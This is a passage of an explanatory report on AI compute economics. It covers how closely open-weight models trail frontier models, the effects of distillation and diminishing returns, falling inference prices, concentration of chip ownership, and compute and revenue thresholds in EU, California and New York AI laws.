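The four-month figure may be slightly low. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points. The frontier has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so a gap of that size equals about seven months of progress. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Scores have wide error ranges, though, so a difference of a month or two between methods is not surprising.

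The gaming GPU in the table is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. In July 2025, a model from LG that fits on it scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so small models may take somewhat longer to catch up in real use.

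There is a similar dispute about larger open models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that a popular index makes them look closer to the frontier than they are, and that the best closed models keep becoming useful for more valuable tasks. It predicts that open models will stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and software can check the answers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by open models. They say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

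The longer delays for furniture assembly and cyber capabilities suggest the general index understates the gap on some tasks. Even so, seven months is much shorter than the years the catch-up formula gives.

### Why open models follow so closely

Epoch AI's compute estimates allow a direct comparison. With compute on both sides, hardware prices drop out and the expected delay is

t = ln(larger compute ÷ smaller compute) ÷ ln a

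In each row of the table, an open-weight model scored about the same on the ECI as an earlier closed model.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Difference in compute | Expected delay with a = 3 | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 8-fold | 1.9 years | 3 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 86-fold | 4.1 years | 7 months |

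Training methods cannot have improved fast enough to explain an eightfold saving in three months, which would be a rate of several thousand-fold a year. Part of the explanation is that the largest run is not always the most efficient. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher with an estimated eighth of the compute. The estimates for both models are speculative, but a developer trying to catch up clearly has a smaller gap to close if it compares itself with the cheapest model at a given level of capability.

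Followers also benefit from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one and so gains from the stronger model's training run without paying for it. In Epoch AI's data, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025, reached 59%, so most of that gain was possible without R1's output. Distillation cannot work until the stronger model exists, which is one reason followers can come close to the frontier without taking the lead.

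The companies behind open models also have substantial budgets. Some open-weight models come from OpenAI and Google, and many others from Alibaba. Even Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spent an estimated $216 million on research compute in a year. The smaller open-model developers still have much less money than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

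A tenfold disadvantage causes a shorter delay if the follower's compute grows along with the leader's. The frontier's effective compute grows about 15× a year (5× from compute and 3× from algorithms), so a follower who always has a tenth of the leader's compute would be

ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months behind. This is closer to the measured delays, but the known figures do not fully support the explanation. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ about a year later, which is much slower growth than 5× a year. Distillation, copied methods and tuning for benchmarks probably explain much of the remaining difference, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

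A developer with $10 million who wants to train an equivalent model independently would probably wait much longer than four to seven months.

### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Even if leaders keep outspending everyone else, the extra money may buy less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will make models converge. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57× a year with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a run. Both start with the same budget and benefit equally from better hardware (1.4× a year) and algorithms (2.8× a year). Their models follow

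loss = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

where loss measures how badly a model predicts text and 1.7 is the part that no amount of compute can remove.

The leader pulls ahead at first, but later it has little removable loss left, while the meek developer still has plenty. If g is the growth factor of the leader's spending, the gap is widest after

ln[ln(h × a × g) ÷ ln(h × a)] ÷ (0.155 × ln g) ≈ 3.3 years

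The gap in loss is then 0.20. It shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, although by the tenth year the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. The timing depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.057, taken from older research, the gap peaks after about nine years.

In the same model, the gap widens when measured in years. On a logarithmic scale, the meek developer's effective compute grows only about half as fast as the leader's. After ten years, the meek developer is 4.8 years behind, matching the leader's model from year 5.2. After twenty years, it is 9.6 years behind. Models converge only in the sense that an old frontier model becomes almost as good as a new one. Whether that helps small developers depends on how much a small difference in loss matters.

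For many tasks, a gap in compute may matter little. Scores on a multiple-choice exam cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who is far behind in compute can still approach the leader's score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to the compute used to run a model. It finds that gaps must eventually close on any bounded measure, such as benchmark accuracy. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks, has no upper limit, but the paper also points to sharply diminishing returns on this measure from using more compute to run a model.

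Long tasks can magnify a small difference, though. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, they will complete a 20-step task 36% and 12% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, accepting a 5% chance of error:

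tokens needed ≈ 2.65 ÷ gap in loss

An ideal observer could therefore identify the leader's model from 13 tokens when the gap is widest, and from about 220 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, after twenty years. A human reader would need much more text, so the result does not show that users would notice.

The evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models at any price. But wealthy companies train many of those cheap models, so the finding is more relevant to users than to small developers. When the researchers compared models with a similar number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

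The convergence argument also applies only to models that learn from a fixed body of human text. Its proponents are unsure whether it holds when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, both now important parts of training. They accept that a developer with growing compute might keep pulling ahead in competitive settings.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In the convergence model, better algorithms help a $1,000 run as much as a billion-dollar one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption by removing modern improvements from a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding estimates from other research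 for better data and other changes brought the factor to about 76, compared with the published estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 models gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefit grows with compute, accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

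The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in the experiment had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in how performance scales with model size and data, and found that their effect was small. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes inventions that help at every scale from those that help mainly with large amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer gives a 10–50× gain at large scale, while multi-query attention, a smaller change to the same design, gives almost no training gain.

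The difference is large for very small developers. A 76-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5× a year. If the meek developer's algorithms improved at that rate and the leader's at 2.8×, the gap in loss after ten years would be 0.25 instead of 0.09. The gap would take about twenty years to shrink to 0.09. This is a pessimistic case, because the 76-fold figure comes from models much smaller than a $1,000 run can produce.

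At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a $10 million budget buys about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, hundreds of times the compute of the 2023 models in the extrapolation. A developer with that budget should get most of the large-scale gains.

A more serious problem for the catch-up formula is that a follower saves compute only through methods the first developer did not use. The efficiency of the newest type of transformer in the study grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, simply because its advantage increases with model size, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A developer matching a recent frontier model gains nothing from the transformer itself, since the frontier model already uses it. If no important new methods appeared, *a* would fall to 1 and only cheaper hardware would reduce the cost.

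### The price of running a fixed capability

Most people only need to run a model, and the price of running one follows its own trend. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

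| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The estimate for software is so uncertain that the price of a given software score may not have fallen at all. A user with a tenth of the money would wait about 17 months for the same science score and 11 months for the same mathematics score. The rate of decline also varied within GPQA Diamond, where the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

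The price of running a benchmark reflects what a user pays for a task better than the price per token does, because newer models often use many more tokens per answer. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of declines as fast as 1,000× a year.

To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The price of a given score still fell about 3.2× a year on both GPQA Diamond, a science test, and AIME, but only when they counted the models with the best value. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted figures were 1.9× for AIME and 0.85× for GPQA Diamond, which means no measurable progress on the latter.

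Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year. Both trends can hold at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much of it, the best answer costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant. The estimate of rising costs for the best model rests on only a handful of record-setting models, so the rate is uncertain. If both trends continue, users with a fixed task will pay less each year, while those who always need the best model will pay more.

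## Who can train and use frontier models now

By mid-2025, at least 12 developers had trained or started training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, about half the compute of GPT-4. Only two of them, xAI and Anthropic, had models estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Far more people can use such models than can train them, but their access depends on cost, laws, suppliers and the developers' decisions.

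### Developers above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly announced models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. The table groups them by the country where each developer has its headquarters.

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

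The count is approximate. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection only just reach the threshold, and Meta was still training one of its two models, Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ FLOP but that could be above it. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

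Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, released in July 2025, also has an estimate above that threshold. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, so some of them may exceed it too.

American companies made 79% of the models on the list and Chinese companies 12%. The gap is narrower among smaller models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that, as of September 2025, the United States had developed just over half of the known models above 10²³ FLOP and China a quarter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 American, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean notable models released in 2025.

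### Forecasts and the outcome so far

Two groups published forecasts of model counts in the spring of 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and that models within a factor of ten of the largest run would use about 90% of that training compute. The result depends heavily on the largest run's share of training compute. If that share is half, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it is 5%, as many as 20 can.

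Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the hardware cost of the largest training run. In its median scenario, that cost rises to $200 billion by 2030, with 11 models a year near the frontier.

| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) |
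| Epoch AI, above 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10 | About 30 (10–80) |

The ranges in the first two rows are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's 10 and 80 come from its conservative and aggressive scenarios. Both groups used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP looks reasonable. Developers announced about two models a month above that level in 2024. At the same pace, the total would have risen from 33 in mid-2025 to 45 by the end of the year, which matches their median. There appears to be no full count for that date to confirm the forecast.

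The forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP look too high so far, although secrecy makes them hard to test. Reaching 24 models by the end of 2026 would take 21 more in the year and a half after Grok 4, which still held the compute record in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its successor, GPT-5, used an estimated eighth of Grok 4's compute, about the same as GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4.5's disappointing reception added to doubts about the value of larger pre-training runs, but argues that the race to scale them up is not over.

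Epoch AI's median scenario also assumed that the number of notable models would grow 18% a year, but Stanford HAI found fewer releases in 2025 than in 2024. Late additions to the database could change that comparison.

### Who owns and who uses the chips

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share is its own TPUs, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

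Companies that own AI chips don't necessarily train models with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
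| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38% of the roughly 16 million operating worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a company can develop frontier models without owning chips, but it then depends on suppliers that may also be its rivals. Google supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and SpaceX rents computing power to both.

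The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China holds 15%. The dataset covers only part of the world's AI chips, so these shares are rough.

### Universities and public computing

Public institutions once had a much larger share of this computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the total in its dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

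JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, is one of the largest publicly funded machines. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation would provide about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than three times GPT-4's training compute but a seventh of Grok 4's. Many research projects also have to share the machine. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the table, had about 25 times as much computing power as JUPITER at the end of 2025.

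Most academic budgets are far smaller. A research group with $1 million could rent enough chips for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour. That is somewhat more than the training compute of GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020, but a thousandth of Grok 4's.

American states have started to plan shared computing for researchers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, creates a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. According to a PolicyRisk summary, the consortium must report by 1 January 2027, and this part of the law takes effect only if the Legislature funds it. New York has the Empire AI research consortium. The state's frontier AI law appears to exempt Empire AI and academic research, judging from a BillTrack50 summary.

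### How falling costs change the reach of a law

Lawmakers use training compute to identify models that may pose serious risks, because it correlates with capability and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed threshold covers cheaper runs every year. At $2.74 per H100-hour, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

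70 million × $2.74 ≈ $190 million

If the compute a dollar buys grows 49% a year, the same run five years later costs

$190 million ÷ 1.49⁵ ≈ $26 million

The cost of training a model at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls from $19 million to $2.6 million. A rule that applied to a dozen wealthy companies could then apply to many start-ups.

A dollar threshold has the opposite problem, because ever larger runs could stay below it as hardware improves. A budget of $100 million now pays for about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and after five more years of improvement at 49% a year it would pay for 3.8 × 10²⁶. Adjusting the threshold for general inflation would not help, because the 49% rate is already adjusted for inflation.

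Some proposals have required a model to exceed both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million. At current prices, any run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs well over $100 million, so the compute test alone determines which models are covered. After about 1.6 years of falling prices, such a run would cost less than $100 million, and the dollar test would start to exempt some models that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

A dollar test is also harder to apply. At the $1.70 rent that SemiAnalysis recorded in October 2025, a developer with 50% utilisation could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for $95 million. At the advertised median rent of $3.53 a year later, a developer with 30% utilisation would have paid $330 million for the same run. The law would have to specify which price to use, and a developer could still be exempt because it used its chips efficiently.

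Neither kind of threshold accounts for improvements in training methods. If these cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 a year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP by using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, or 4 × 10²³ in five. At the same rate of hardware improvement, the training run in five years would cost about $110,000. A fixed compute threshold may therefore cover many ordinary models in future while missing new ones that are as capable as the models it was written for.

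### The tests lawmakers chose

| Law | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Run costs over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Enacted in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Over 10²⁶ operations | Run costs over $100 million | Replaced in 2026 |
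| New York RAISE Act, amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue of $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses systemic risk, and gives the model's provider extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds. For models that power AI agents, their autonomy or use of tools may decide the matter. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that its AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

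The number of models the EU regulates differs from the number trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning explain that models available only in China fall outside the EU's rules, and that video generators such as OpenAI's Sora may not qualify as general-purpose. But companies that modify someone else's model could be covered.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. Its drafters expected this definition to become outdated, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis describes an amendment that would have let a state body update it from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself," according to the committee's *SB 53* analysis.

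SB 53 dropped the cost of the training run as a test for coverage. The enacted text, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer whose model exceeds 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

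New York later adopted the same test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the first version combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a $100 million training cost. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier training. It also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's output if they cost more than $5 million, and it excluded universities doing academic research. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced that text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the large-developer test now depends on revenue and that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

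A revenue test does not weaken as chips get cheaper, and revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run. But it measures a company's income, which may have little to do with the risk its model poses. A start-up could raise a billion dollars from investors, train one of the world's largest models and still have only the lighter duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

California's legislature partly acknowledged the problem of better training methods in SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify whether it does.

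Another option is to regulate models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this test through 2028. For fixed thresholds, their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. The moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. The threshold would also drop older models as the frontier advanced, even if they remained just as dangerous.

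### What cost forecasts leave out

A business that rents a frontier model usually takes on none of these developer duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build on models from others.

But the developer decides what to sell. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon the same month. Chip price forecasts can't be used to predict when such capabilities will reach the public, because most customers are kept out by developers' restrictions rather than by price. Open-weight models may offer similar capabilities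 some months later.

American export controls have a similar effect on chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its count of Chinese companies' holdings mainly on chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the controls, such as the H800, H20 and MI308X, and on Huawei's Ascend chips. It leaves out smuggled chips, so China may have more computing power than estimated. Chinese developers can also rent computing abroad, though the 2026 rules that made Asian data centres lose their Chinese customers have made that harder.

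Some Chinese developers could afford a large run if they could get enough chips. Z.ai's estimated $216 million of research compute in a year would cover one run of 10²⁶ FLOP at October's rental prices, with little left for experiments. Z.ai might not be able to get the chips, however. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, and even developers not subject to export controls struggled to find that much capacity in 2026.

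### Lasting concentration or wide use

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer and can spend more on the next model. They expect intense competition among less capable models, which cost less to train.

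The counts above fit that argument fairly well, since 12 developers have reached 10²⁵ FLOP but estimates confirm only two at 10²⁶. The leaders' growing share of the world's compute also fits it. Still, several companies compete at the frontier, and none is close to a monopoly. Serving customers also costs more than the argument assumes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so a company with more customers needs many more chips.

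In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies, whether or not they lead in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, the United States pulled ahead of its rivals partly because it trained many mechanical engineers and used machine tools in a wide range of industries. For AI, the argument implies that the number of companies and workers who can use good models matters more than the number of developers who can train the best one.

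Open-weight models and the falling price of a fixed capability both support that view. But a factory could keep using a machine tool it had bought, while a customer of a closed model can lose access whenever the developer changes its terms. Open-weight models avoid this risk, but their supply depends on well-funded companies continuing to release them.

A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for most everyday work, and there Ding's argument is probably the better one. It is less convincing where a small lead can decide the outcome. If one side can find a flaw in widely used software months before the other, it matters a great deal who trained the better model and whom the developer allows to use it.
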